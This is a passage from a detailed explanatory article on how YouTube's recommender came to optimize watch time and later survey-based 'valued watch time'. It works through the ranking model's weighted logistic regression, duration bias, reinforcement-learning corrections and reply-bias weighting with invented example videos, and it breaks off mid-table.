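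The written goal set growth targets for parts of the company including the search team, the main app, viewing on televisions and gaming, so a team could judge its work by the hours it added. When Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, YouTube was about a third of the way to the goal. She recalls that it "gave our tech people a North Star" in a passage of Mark Bergen's Bloomberg article reproduced in Boffo Socko's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (2019). A source told Business Insider that viewing had passed 500 million hours a day by mid-2015, and it reached a billion in October 2016. If the 2015 figure is right, viewing doubled in about 15 months.

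Goodrow (2017), in *You know what’s cool?*, announced the result and repeated that time spent was a better guide than views to "whether a viewer really enjoyed it". He said the billion hours represented people's enjoyment. But total hours also rise when more people use the site, even if each person watches no longer. Tandon reports that in 2015 viewing hours rose 60% year on year and daily viewers rose 40%, which implies that time per daily viewer grew by only about 14%. Most of that year's growth came from a larger audience, so the billion hours are weak evidence that the recommender kept each person watching for much longer.

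Tech Oversight also quotes a harsher statement from June 2012: "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction." The line comes from an employee's review notes on an iPhone app for creators. A single phrase in notes on another product doesn't establish what the recommender was maximizing. The billion-hour target is far better documented, since Doerr's book, The Information, the company's own announcement and courtroom testimony all confirm it.

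### Longer videos, padding and videos for children

The watch-time measure gave creators a reason to make longer videos, because a video's length limits how long someone can watch it. Suppose the maker of Video B adds slow-motion replays and chat to the match highlights, and the average viewer now stays for nine minutes instead of six. With the same number of clicks, the video rises from 300 minutes of watch time per 1,000 impressions to 450, nearly level with the conspiracy documentary, though it shows no more of the match. This works only up to a point, because people leave when a video drags.

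By August 2012, five months after the switch, YouTube had heard from some creators who were deliberately making longer videos, and it warned them that a comedy sketch can go on too long. In March it had said that a video could be one minute long or an hour, provided that people stopped clicking away. This was fair advice about boring videos, but it left out the advantage of a long video that people keep watching.

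It is harder to show that videos became longer overall. Digiday cites a study by Tubular Labs, a video analytics company, in which top YouTube videos averaged 12 minutes in 2015, against 1.5 minutes for top Facebook videos. Without a figure from before 2012, we can't tell whether the switch to watch time made YouTube's videos longer. Comscore's average for online videos in the US rose from 5.2 minutes in March 2011 to 6.4 minutes in March 2012, too soon for the switch to have had much effect. By January 2013, MarketingCharts reports, it had fallen to 5.7 minutes. These averages include Hulu and other sites, so they could hide a change on YouTube, but they don't show that online videos in general became longer in the first year after the switch.

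Padding is even harder to measure, because a thorough tutorial and a slow one can be the same length. Creators also had other reasons to make longer videos, since advertising paid better on longer views and YouTube was directly funding and promoting more substantial programs. The incentive to pad is clear, and YouTube acknowledged that creators responded to it, but nobody has shown how much of the lengthening was padding or how much of that padding the ranking caused.

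Watch time is an especially poor guide to value when the viewer is a small child. The argument that people spend their scarce time on videos they value assumes that a bored viewer can leave, as an adult can. A toddler may not know how to choose another video, doesn't think of time as scarce, and may happily watch the same song over and over. YouTube also starts the next video automatically. A producer can therefore get a lot of watch time from cheap, nearly identical videos, and making hundreds of them raises the chance that one will be recommended.

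James Bridle described such videos in the 2017 essay *Something Is Wrong on the Internet*. Channels turned out nursery rhymes and imitation cartoons in great numbers, some of them disturbing, under titles strung together from popular search words. Bridle's examples don't show how common these videos were or that the use of watch time caused them. Titles full of search words help people find a video, much as copied tags had helped the reply girls, but they don't keep a child watching. Producers also earned advertising money from each video. Watch time probably made the business more profitable, but the evidence that it caused these videos is weaker than the evidence for any other effect attributed to it.

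By 2019, critics inside and outside YouTube were making the broader complaint that the focus on watch time had rewarded "outlandish and offensive videos" (Fortune, 2019). Some also said it steered viewers toward political extremes. A YouTube spokeswoman replied that the company had made the change to reduce deceptive clickbait. Watch time can reduce clickbait and still reward sensational videos. Among the invented videos, it ranks the misleading fight clip last but leaves the sensational compilation first.

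## How watch time was built into the ranking model

To rank by watch time, YouTube has to estimate how long someone would watch a video if they clicked on it. In 2016, four years after the switch to watch time, Covington and Adams explained how the site did this. The 2012 system probably worked differently, since their paper is about the gains from moving to deep learning, which uses neural networks with several layers.

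Watch time mattered mainly in the second of the system's two stages. In the first, the engineers trained the candidate generator to predict which video a person would watch next. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), a trade-press reading of the paper, quotes its description of the training method. The engineers picked a random watch from someone's history and gave the model only what that person had done before it. They included watches on other websites, because a model trained only on YouTube's own recommendations would rarely have suggested new videos. The generator passed a few hundred videos to the ranking model, which estimated watch time.

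### From a viewer's history to one number

The ranking model scored each impression separately, using hundreds of inputs. About half were categories, such as the video's identifier, and half were quantities. The most informative inputs described the viewer's history with similar videos, such as how many videos they had watched from the same channel and when they last watched one on the same topic. The model also ranked a video lower the next time the page loaded if YouTube had recently suggested it and the viewer hadn't watched it.

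A neural network needs its inputs as numbers on similar scales. The engineers gave each category an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until categories with similar effects have similar lists. They replaced each quantity with the fraction of recorded values below it, so a figure higher than 70% of the others became 0.7. They also included the square and square root of that fraction, which made it easier for the network to learn effects that accelerate or level off.

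The numbers then passed through three layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units. Each unit took a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaced any negative result with zero. The last step combined the 256 outputs into a single number, *x*.

### Clicks weighted by minutes

Logistic regression turns *x* into a probability *q*, using the rule that the odds, q/(1 − q), equal eˣ. In the ordinary version every impression counts equally, and *q* estimates the chance of a click. Covington and Adams kept the label of clicked or not clicked but changed the weights. Each clicked impression counted in proportion to its watch time *Tᵢ*, and each unclicked impression counted as one. Training then makes this penalty small:

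−Σ Tᵢ log q (over clicked impressions) − Σ log(1 − q) (over unclicked impressions)

To see what the model learns, take *N* impressions that it can't tell apart, of which viewers clicked *k*. The model has to give them all the same *q*. The penalty is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when

ΣTᵢ / q = (N − k) / (1 − q)

Rearranging gives the odds:

q / (1 − q) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

The odds are therefore the total watch time divided by the number of unclicked impressions. Dividing the top and bottom by *N*, the total number of impressions, gives E[T]/(1 − p), where E[T] is the average watch time per impression (counting unclicked impressions as zero) and *p* is the click-through rate. When *p* is small, 1 − p is close to one and the odds are close to E[T], so YouTube could use eˣ directly as its estimate of expected watch time.

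For the four invented videos, with watch time in minutes, the results are:

| Video | Minutes ÷ unclicked impressions | Learned odds | True minutes per impression | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, misleading fight clip | 60 / 880 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 14% |
| B, real match highlights | 300 / 950 | 0.316 | 0.300 | 5% |
| C, sensational compilation | 720 / 940 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 6% |
| D, conspiracy documentary | 480 / 960 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 4% |

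The approximation is good enough to put the videos in the right order. It overestimates A's expected watch time the most because A has the highest click-through rate, so the ranking still slightly favors clicks. Measuring in seconds instead of minutes would multiply all four odds by 60 and leave the order unchanged. *q* is no longer the chance of a click, since it is 0.43 for C although only 6% of viewers click on it.

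The approximation fails when people click often. If half of viewers click on one video and watch for two minutes, while a tenth click on another and watch for 15, the second gets more watch time per impression (1.5 minutes versus 1). But the learned odds are 2 for the first and 1.67 for the second, so the model ranks the first higher. At a click-through rate of 90%, the estimate would be ten times the true value. One remedy is to count each clicked impression a second time, as an unclicked one with a weight of one. The denominator then becomes *N*, and the odds equal E[T] exactly.

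In a feed that plays each video automatically, as Shorts does, there are no unclicked impressions, so the formula divides by zero. Zhan, Pei and colleagues faced this problem when they tested YouTube's method at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022). They treated a view as a "click" if it lasted longer than 60% of all views, which makes *p* large, at about 0.4. The method ordered 69.4% of pairs of videos correctly, compared with 68.4% for a model that predicted watch time directly, but its average error in watch time was more than twice as large. The large *p* probably explains part of that error, so the result is weak evidence about how the method performs on YouTube's homepage, where click rates are low.

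### How well the model predicted

Covington and Adams tested their models on the following day's data. They took pairs of impressions from the same page, one clicked and one not. If the model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the time spent on the clicked video as mispredicted. The loss was the mispredicted share of all watch time, so random scores would give about 50%.

| Hidden layers | Mispredicted watch time |
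|---|---|
| None | 41.6% |
| 256 units | 36.9% |
| 1,024 units | 35.8% |
| 1,024, then 512 | 34.7% |
| 1,024, then 512, then 256 | 34.6% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a first layer, and the third layer added almost nothing. The engineers chose the largest network because it gave the best result within their limit on computing time. It still mispredicted over a third of watch time, but the comparisons were hard because an earlier system had already selected both videos in each pair as good enough to show.

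Two further tests used the same three layers. Leaving the squares and square roots out of the inputs raised the loss by 0.2%, while giving clicked and unclicked impressions equal weight raised it by 4.1%. The weighting therefore mattered far more, but the tests measured minutes watched, which gave an advantage to a model trained on minutes. They didn't measure whether viewers preferred the results.

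The engineers used such tests to guide development but relied on live A/B experiments for the final decision, because the results didn't always match. They also kept adjusting the ranking formula based on live results, and described it as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression". The training target counted only the time spent on the recommended video, so the paper doesn't establish Tubefilter's conclusion that the algorithm was weighted toward longer sessions. The formula didn't include session length either, although live tests could have favored longer sessions.

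Tweedie regression is an alternative to weighted logistic regression for predicting watch time. Most impressions lead to no viewing and a few lead to a great deal, which makes watch time hard to fit with ordinary regression. The Tweedie distribution, which insurers use for claims, allows for many zeros and a long spread of positive amounts. Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025) applied it at Tubi, an ad-funded streaming service, in *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*. In a one-week live test against Tubi's watch-time-weighted model, viewing time rose by 0.15% and revenue by 0.4%, but the share of users who watched for more than five minutes fell by 0.17%.

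In a simulation, the new method produced 21% more watch time than the weighted model, but this figure is less convincing. The paper's printed formula for the weighted model multiplies every example by its viewing time, so unclicked impressions get a weight of zero, whereas YouTube gave them a weight of one. If the simulation followed that formula, it tested a much weaker method than YouTube's.

### Why the target favors long videos

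Suppose 5% of viewers click on each of the two earlier videos about fixing a dripping tap, and everyone who clicks watches to the end. The learned odds are then 0.105 for the two-minute video and 0.421 for the padded eight-minute one.

Engineers call this duration bias. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) explains that longer videos "mechanically" allow longer watch times, so a model trained on unadjusted minutes may favor them too much. If a company wants minutes, the model is correct to predict four times as many from the longer tap video. The score is biased only when it is used to measure how much the video interests or helps people.

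Zhan and colleagues distinguish two effects of video length. A longer video tends to get more watch time from an equally interested viewer, and they want the model to keep this effect because it is real. But length also influences which videos the system shows, and therefore which data it learns from, and they want to remove that influence. They argue that weighted logistic regression strengthens it, because long views carry the largest weights and training focuses on them over short views. The system then shows more long videos and collects more data about them.

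Over 11 months at Kuaishou, impressions went increasingly to longer videos, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to the goal of maximizing watch time. The shift fits their explanation, but creators may also have uploaded more long videos during those months. Kuaishou's feed also differs from YouTube's homepage, so the finding may not apply to YouTube.

Their remedy compares each view with other views of videos of similar length:

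1. Sort the training data by video length and divide it into equal groups.
2. Replace each watch time with its rank within its group. Forty seconds might rank high for a one-minute video and low for a ten-minute one.
3. Train one model to predict the rank.
4. Convert the predicted rank back into watch time, using the figures for that group.

In the offline test, with about 1.3 billion views, Zhan and colleagues' method put roughly 71.5% of pairs in the right order, compared with 69.4% for the weighted method. They then ran a 24-hour live test with more than 15 million users in each group. Compared with direct prediction of watch time, their method raised total watch time by 0.75% and the weighted method raised it by 0.18%. Likes rose by 1.0% under the weighted method and by 0.25% under theirs, though the smaller increase was within the margin of error.

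This method still gives long videos an advantage because of the fourth step. It predicts minutes more accurately and then ranks by minutes, so the padded tap video would still rank higher. Kuaishou launched it because it increased watch time, not to remove the advantage of length altogether.

Other methods try to estimate interest separately from video length, and *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) compares several. The simplest is completion rate, or retention, which can favor short videos such as the song in the earlier example. Watch-time gain measures how far a view exceeds a reference level, such as the viewer's average. Another approach treats a video's length as a cutoff on watch time and estimates how long the viewer would have continued. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian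 Mixture Network* (2025) explains that someone who finishes a one-minute video might have watched for five if it had lasted that long.

*Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) adds that people spend some time even on videos that don't interest them, at least long enough to find that out. Its method considers how long people watch videos of a given length when they are interested and when they aren't. If those figures are seven minutes and one minute for a ten-minute video, an average watch time of four minutes would suggest that about half the viewers were interested. Both figures have to be estimated because nobody observes interest directly.

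Recent work has moved toward predicting watch time more precisely, which isn't the same as correcting for video length. Feng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation*, also from Kuaishou, divide a video into segments and predict whether the viewer will reach each one. They multiply each segment's length by the chance that the viewer watches it, then add the results to get the expected watch time. They argue that this reduces duration bias, but a longer video still has more segments to add up. Their results are hard to rely on because parts of the results section describe a different system. *DADF* (2026) leaves an existing watch-time model unchanged and adds a second model to correct its errors, choosing the correction based on video length. It explicitly does not try to estimate interest independently of length.

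In *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026), YouTube describes a correction for a different bias. The method, now running on the site, adjusts predictions of satisfaction for how familiar a viewer already is with a creator or genre. It increased the share of watch time spent on videos new to the viewer, while total watch time stayed level or rose slightly. The change could help less familiar creators, but it wouldn't stop a padded video from outscoring a short one.

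### Counting what viewers watch next

Crediting each recommendation only with the time spent watching that video also ignores what the viewer does afterwards. Someone with 24 minutes to spare could watch two 12-minute videos or four six-minute ones. The total watch time is the same, but each longer video gets twice the credit. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, can also credit a recommendation with later viewing.

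In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel, Covington and colleagues (2018) describe a recommender they built at YouTube using reinforcement learning. The system was one of many candidate generators, so a separate model ranked its suggestions. It learned a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of recommending video *a* to a viewer whose history and situation are summarized as *s*.

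Each recommendation earned an immediate reward *r* that reflected "different user activities". The reward was zero if the viewer didn't click. The engineers then added up the rewards from that moment on, counting later ones for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a number below one. Training made the model more likely to choose recommendations with a high total reward. Chen and colleagues say they aim for long-term satisfaction and list clicks and watch time as possible signs of it. But the total covered only four to ten hours, so it could include the rest of an evening's viewing but not whether the viewer was glad of it a month later. YouTube later added predicted survey answers to the reward.

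### Learning from an older system's choices

Chen and colleagues use ten items worth 1 to 10 points to show how records from an older system can skew a new one's choices. The old policy shows the worst item most often, ten times in 55, and the best only once in 55. A learner that doesn't correct for this imbalance chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. The worst item scores 1 × 10 and the best 10 × 1, so the learner picks each about 4.5% of the time and picks the middling items most often.

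The correction multiplies each record by π(a | s)/β(a | s), where π and β are the new and old policies' probabilities of making that recommendation. If the new policy would show a video 3% of the time and the old one showed it 1% of the time, the record counts three times. In the simulation, this correction led the learner to choose the best item every time.

Applying this at YouTube required compromises. The records came from several systems that didn't store their probabilities, so the engineers trained part of the network to estimate β. They corrected only for the current recommendation, not later ones, which introduced a small bias but made the estimates more stable. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several steps. Chen and colleagues also capped the weights at about 20, because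 a rare recommendation that happened to do well could otherwise dominate training. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced watch time by 0.52%.

A further correction was needed because YouTube shows many videos at once. A policy designed to pick one video puts nearly all its probability on the best, even if the second is almost as good. If the system draws *K* times from the policy, a video's chance of appearing at least once is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Using this chance in training multiplies each update by

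K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

With *K* = 16, the value YouTube used, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never picks, 3.3 for one it picks 10% of the time, and below 0.1 for one it picks 30% of the time. Training therefore raises a good video's probability quickly until the video is likely to appear on the page, then raises it much less, so that other good videos can also become likely to appear.

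In the live tests, watch time and the number of videos watched did not rise together. The correction for old data nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. It did not significantly change watch time, but people watched 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. Adding the correction for multiple videos then raised watch time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%, which they also counted as an improvement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions against adding such effects together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

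A gain of 0.85% is large for one candidate generator among many. Zhan and colleagues put the typical gain from a new algorithm at Kuaishou at about 0.1%. The 0.85% gain is good evidence that the second correction increased viewing. The claim about enjoyment is weaker because it is based on the number of videos watched, a measure YouTube had stopped trusting in 2012.

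## Satisfaction surveys and valued watch time

The number of minutes or videos that someone watches is only indirect evidence of enjoyment, so YouTube also asks. It shows viewers a short survey about a video they watched recently and invites them to give it one to five stars. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Goodrow used these ratings to define valued watch time, which is the time people spend on videos that they rate four or five stars. For a set of views, this is

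valued watch time = v₁T₁ + v₂T₂ + … + vₙTₙ

where each *T* is the minutes watched and each *v* is 1 if the viewer gives four or five stars and 0 otherwise. Three stars count for no more than one, and five count for no more than four. YouTube also asks for the reason behind a low or high rating, such as whether the video was inspirational or meaningful, but the definition uses only the stars.

In *Cristos Goodrow*, a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodrow gave an example of what plain watch time misses. He once flicked through television channels late at night and ended up watching the action film *Under Siege 2*. If someone had asked him the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed or read a book. On YouTube, the film would have added to his watch time but not to his valued watch time. Completion rate has the same weakness, because people sometimes finish a disappointing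 film and may leave a good tutorial once they have learned what they need.

Likes are closer to ratings, but viewers have to volunteer them, and people use the buttons differently. Goodrow said in the interview that likes and dislikes predict satisfaction, though not perfectly. YouTube found a similar problem with subscriptions. Some people watched a few channels heavily without subscribing because they thought it cost money, while others subscribed to congratulate a creator whose videos they didn't really watch. With a survey, YouTube chooses the video and asks everyone the same question. But the company also uses "satisfaction" to cover more than survey answers. A YouTube leaflet lists likes and dislikes under that heading alongside surveys, so a statement that the site optimizes for satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean it optimizes for valued watch time.

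Valued watch time still counts minutes, so longer videos keep an advantage. Suppose 80% of viewers would give each of the two videos about the dripping tap four or five stars. The two-minute video gets 1.6 valued minutes per view and the padded eight-minute one gets 6.4. Padding lowers this measure only if it drives viewers away or annoys them enough to lower their ratings.

### The four videos by valued minutes

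Multiplying the watch time of the four invented videos by the share of viewers who would rate them highly gives a new order.

| Video | Minutes per 1,000 impressions | Viewers who would give 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, conspiracy documentary | 480 | 85% | 408 |
| B, real match highlights | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| C, sensational compilation | 720 | 30% | 216 |
| A, misleading fight clip | 60 | 10% | 6 |

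The compilation drops from first place to third, just below the real highlights. The conspiracy documentary leads by a wide margin because its viewers keep watching and say they liked it. YouTube's executives knew about this problem early on. Reuters' *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017) quotes Goodrow as saying that the company would love its satisfaction measure to push down videos denying the moon landing, but that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things".

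The table assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for the same length of time. People who like a video probably stay longer, and this could change the order. Of the 60 people who click on C, 18 would rate it highly. If those 18 stayed for 17 minutes and the other 42 for just under ten, the average would still be 12 minutes, but C would have 306 valued minutes, more than B would have even if all 300 of its minutes counted. To calculate valued watch time correctly, YouTube needs to know which viewers were satisfied as well as how many.

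### When surveys began to affect recommendations

In the January 2019 post that announced the demotion of borderline videos, YouTube wrote that "a few years ago" it had responded to clickbait by focusing on "viewer satisfaction instead of views". It listed likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent" among its measures. YouTube describes the 2012 switch from views to watch time and the later use of surveys as one change, and gives no year for either. The evidence doesn't support dating the surveys to 2012 or to 2019, though readers who know only the post could easily assume either year.

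YouTube has twice said that it began using satisfaction in its recommendations in 2016. It told The Guardian, for *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018), that it began taking satisfaction into account that year, for example through surveys and likes. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw, for *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (2019), that YouTube changed the recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube made both statements more than a year later and did not specify the month in either.

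Reuters gave an earlier, more specific account in November 2017. It reported that a feature introduced that January used a large, continuous survey to predict which videos people would rank among their recent best. Both dates could be right if YouTube gave surveys some influence in 2016 and added the predictions in January 2017, or the company may have been counting from when it started work. January 2017 is therefore the earliest well-supported date for survey-based recommendations, though 2016 is plausible. Both are at least two years before the January 2019 post.

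McFadden, the engineer whose system YouTube had adapted for watch time in 2012, told Reuters that the idea arose after he watched some "particularly good" videos, including a graduation speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He noticed that YouTube's data contained nothing about how much he liked them. He also worried that too many people felt they were wasting the hours they spent each night on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials. By late 2017 YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of users, and it had reduced the influence of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

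One version of that survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". This wording invites comparison with other videos, so someone who had watched excellent videos all week might call a good one "about average" and still give it four stars. The 2017 question also suited McFadden's purpose better, because valued watch time treats four and five stars alike and so can't distinguish the Wallace speech from a merely good video.

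The shift from watch time to surveys was gradual. In November 2017, Reuters still described viewing time as YouTube's chief goal. *5 questions for YouTube's lead UX researcher* (Avery, 2018) quotes that researcher, Josh Lewandowski, as saying that the company was "really starting to focus on user satisfaction" in product development, advertising and "even our algorithms". In April 2019, Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced an internal metric called "quality watch time" within the previous two years and was still deciding how it should work. Their sources said it affected search results, advertising and payments to creators as well as recommendations. "Quality watch time" may have been an earlier name for valued watch time, but the similar names don't prove it, and YouTube declined to comment.

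### From one answer to a prediction for every viewer

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes how a large recommender uses survey answers. The researchers worked at Google but don't name the platform. It was probably YouTube, because two of them, Minmin Chen and Ed Chi, had co-written the account of YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender. Both later helped add survey predictions to a recommender of that kind.

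Suppose a viewer watched Video B, the match highlights, last night. The system samples the video from her recent history and surveys her about it. It distributes surveys evenly across users, but only about 2% get a reply, since people come to watch videos, not to answer questions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similarly low click-through rate, below 2%, for a survey that asked only whether viewers were satisfied with the video.

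Few videos get enough answers for YouTube to judge them directly. If the site asked about one view in 100 and 2% of the people asked replied, it would get one answer for every 5,000 views. A video with 10,000 views would have two answers, and one with a million would have 200. Two hundred answers are enough to estimate the share of repliers who were satisfied to within about seven percentage points, but not to predict which other viewers would be satisfied.

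The system uses imputation, which means predicting the answers of people who didn't get a survey or didn't reply. If a viewer gives a video four stars, her answer becomes one training example. Engineers can record it as the number four or, more simply, as "satisfied". They combine it with information about the viewer (such as favorite topics and location), the video (such as its topic, age and popularity) and the situation (such as the device and time of day). A neural network learns which combinations go with high ratings. It can estimate how another viewer would rate the same video, or how the same viewer would rate a video that nobody has rated yet. The recommender uses these predictions in ranking, together with predictions of engagement.

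YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data. Goodrow explains in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that the company monitors how closely the model's predictions match these held-back answers. This is a fair test of whether the model has learned a general pattern or only memorized its training examples. But the held-back answers also come from the small minority of viewers who reply, so the test can't show whether the model is right about everyone else.

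### Satisfied viewers reply more often

When Christakopoulou and colleagues grouped surveys by satisfaction score, the groups with higher scores also had higher reply rates. This suggests that an average of the replies would make viewers look more satisfied than they are. The evidence doesn't directly compare satisfied and dissatisfied individuals, because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply would have said.

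Suppose 500 satisfied and 500 dissatisfied viewers receive a survey, and 3% of the satisfied viewers reply but only 1% of the dissatisfied ones do. Satisfied viewers would then send 15 of the 20 replies, or 75%, although they make up only half of the people surveyed.

| Viewers | Number | Reply rate | Replies | Weight per reply | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 500 | 3% | 15 | 33.3 | 500 |
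| Dissatisfied | 500 | 1% | 5 | 100 | 500 |

Of the 20 replies, 15 are favorable, so the survey's estimate is that 75% of viewers were satisfied, when the true figure is 50%. Surveying more viewers wouldn't correct the error, because with a million viewers split in the same way, about 75% of the replies would still be favorable.

The remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which statisticians also use for other unrepresentative data. It weights each reply by one divided by the chance of getting it. A satisfied viewer's reply stands for 33.3 viewers and a dissatisfied viewer's for 100, so each group counts as 500 viewers and the estimated share of satisfied viewers returns to 50%.

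The system doesn't know these chances, so it has to estimate them too. Christakopoulou and colleagues added a second output to their network that predicts whether a viewer will reply. This part can learn from every survey shown, including the 98% that people ignore. To train the part that predicts ratings, they made this sum small:

Σ (1 / predicted chance of a reply) × (error in the predicted rating)

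The sum covers only surveys that got a reply. Because replies are rare, the engineers trained the reply predictor on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then adjusted its predictions to match the true reply rate. This made the predictor learn much faster and become better at predicting who would reply.

Weighting does more for an average than for individual predictions. Suppose the satisfied viewers in the example are all regular viewers of the channel and the dissatisfied ones are all newcomers. A model given data on who is a regular would learn that regulars are satisfied and newcomers aren't, with or without weights, because the replies within each group are representative. Weights help when a model can't fit every group well and would otherwise favor those with the most data. The offline results fit this explanation, since weighting reduced errors for people who were unlikely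 to reply without increasing them for people who were likely to.

In a live A/B test, the weighted model significantly reduced unsatisfying engagement compared with a model that ignored reply bias. The researchers also compared six groups of users with different reply rates. Unsatisfying engagement fell in almost every group, and it fell much more where reply rates were low. It rose slightly in the group that replied most, at 2.6% to 4.8%, which is a natural result of giving frequent repliers less weight. The overall reduction is better evidence than the pattern across groups, because the researchers put users into random buckets and then sorted the buckets by reply rate, so some of the differences between them were probably chance.

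TikTok uses the same correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes in-feed surveys about whether viewers liked a video or found it inappropriate, and a separate model that predicts who will submit an answer. After the whole survey system launched, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, but these figures don't show how much the correction contributed.

### When weighting leaves the bias in place

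The correction works only if the information about viewers and videos accounts for the link between satisfaction and replying. Suppose the satisfied and dissatisfied viewers in the example watch the same channels on the same devices at the same times, so the model's data doesn't distinguish them. They differ only in how much they enjoyed this video. With 20 replies from 1,000 viewers, the model predicts that each viewer has a 2% chance of replying. Every reply gets a weight of 50, and the estimate stays at 75%.

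In symbols, let *x* stand for everything the model knows. The weighting requires that

P(reply | x, satisfied) = P(reply | x, dissatisfied)

For the estimate to be unbiased, viewers the model can't distinguish must be equally likely to reply whether or not they enjoyed the video. Christakopoulou and colleagues write that the estimate becomes unbiased when the predicted reply rates are accurate. But in this example, 20 of the 1,000 viewers replied, so a prediction of 2% is accurate, and the estimate is still biased. The predictions would have to be accurate for satisfied and dissatisfied viewers separately, and the model can't learn those rates because it has no data on how the viewers who didn't reply felt.

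Testing the model on held-back replies can't expose the problem either. A model that predicted a 75% chance of satisfaction for each of these viewers would match the held-back replies on average but be off by 25 percentage points for viewers as a whole. It would be more direct to get answers from a random sample of people who had ignored the survey, perhaps by paying them.

The condition could plausibly fail in several cases. Yu and colleagues found that the number of surveys someone has already submitted is one of the most important inputs for predicting whether they will submit another. That captures a person's general habit, but not whether they skip the survey when a video disappoints them. Strong feelings about a creator can also matter. According to Bergen and Shaw, loyal fans typically give glowing survey responses, and viewers have sometimes coordinated to give a video dislikes and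 bad ratings. A model may identify fans from their watch history, but it would have more trouble identifying someone who had joined a campaign that morning.

Clipping, a further compromise, limits how large or small a weight can be. Without it, someone with a predicted reply rate of 0.1% would get a weight of 1,000, and one careless answer from them would count as much as 30 favorable ones in the example. Christakopoulou and colleagues set the limits using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted reply rates. This makes training more stable, but about half of the predictions lie outside those limits, so the correction is incomplete even when every prediction is right.

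If the percentiles are 1.5% and 2.5%, the weights must fall between 40 and about 67. In the original example, where the model distinguishes the two groups, each favorable reply then counts as 40 instead of 33.3, and each unfavorable one as 67 instead of 100. The weighted totals are 600 and 333, so the estimate is 64%, and weighting removes less than half of the error.

### Rewarding predicted satisfaction

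Google's researchers also used predicted survey answers to change the reward that a reinforcement-learning recommender is trained to maximize. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) presented the method at a workshop in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. The version they published in 2025, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, gives the same method and results, so the findings describe a system from 2021 or earlier. Again, the researchers don't name the platform.

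They first examined whether ratings add anything to what behavior already shows, using more than two million views that people had rated. Viewers who gave more stars had typically watched a larger share of the video. But that share varied widely within each rating, and people who watched the same share gave very different ratings. Completion is only one measure of behavior, so a combination of several might still predict ratings better. Because ratings and viewing are related, the assumption behind the table of valued minutes is doubtful.

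The researchers then trained a network to predict whether a viewer would give four or five stars. Most replies were favorable, so a model could look accurate by predicting that everyone was satisfied. To prevent this, they gave three or five times as much weight in training to answers of one to three stars, then adjusted the predictions to match the actual share of favorable replies. This deals with the shortage of unfavorable answers but not with reply bias. If 75% of replies are favorable when only 50% of viewers are satisfied, the adjustment moves the average prediction toward 75%.

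In tests on held-back survey answers, which video someone watched predicted their rating better than how long they watched it, and using both was considerably better than using either alone. Information about the viewer and the situation alone predicted ratings as well as all the information about the video. This may be partly because some people rate more generously than others, but knowing this wouldn't help the system choose between videos for one person.

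The old reward had counted only engagement. The new one multiplied it by a factor based on the predicted chance *p* that the viewer would be satisfied:

new reward = engagement reward × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

The table applies this to one view of each invented video, using minutes as the engagement reward and the share of satisfied viewers as *p*.

| Video | Minutes | p | Minutes × p | Reward with the cutoff |
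|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, misleading fight clip | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B, real match highlights | 6 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| C, sensational compilation | 12 | 0.30 | 3.6 | 0 |
| D, conspiracy documentary | 12 | 0.85 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Without the cutoff, C would still earn three-quarters as much as B because people watch it for longer. In live tests, multiplying by *p* alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The version with the cutoff did both. Its disadvantage is that the reward jumps from nothing for a view with a predicted chance of 74% to most of the engagement reward for one with 76%. In the actual system *p* differs between viewers, so C could still earn a reward for views by people who are predicted to enjoy it.

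The main live test ran for over a month and compared the new reward with the old one in a single candidate generator.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
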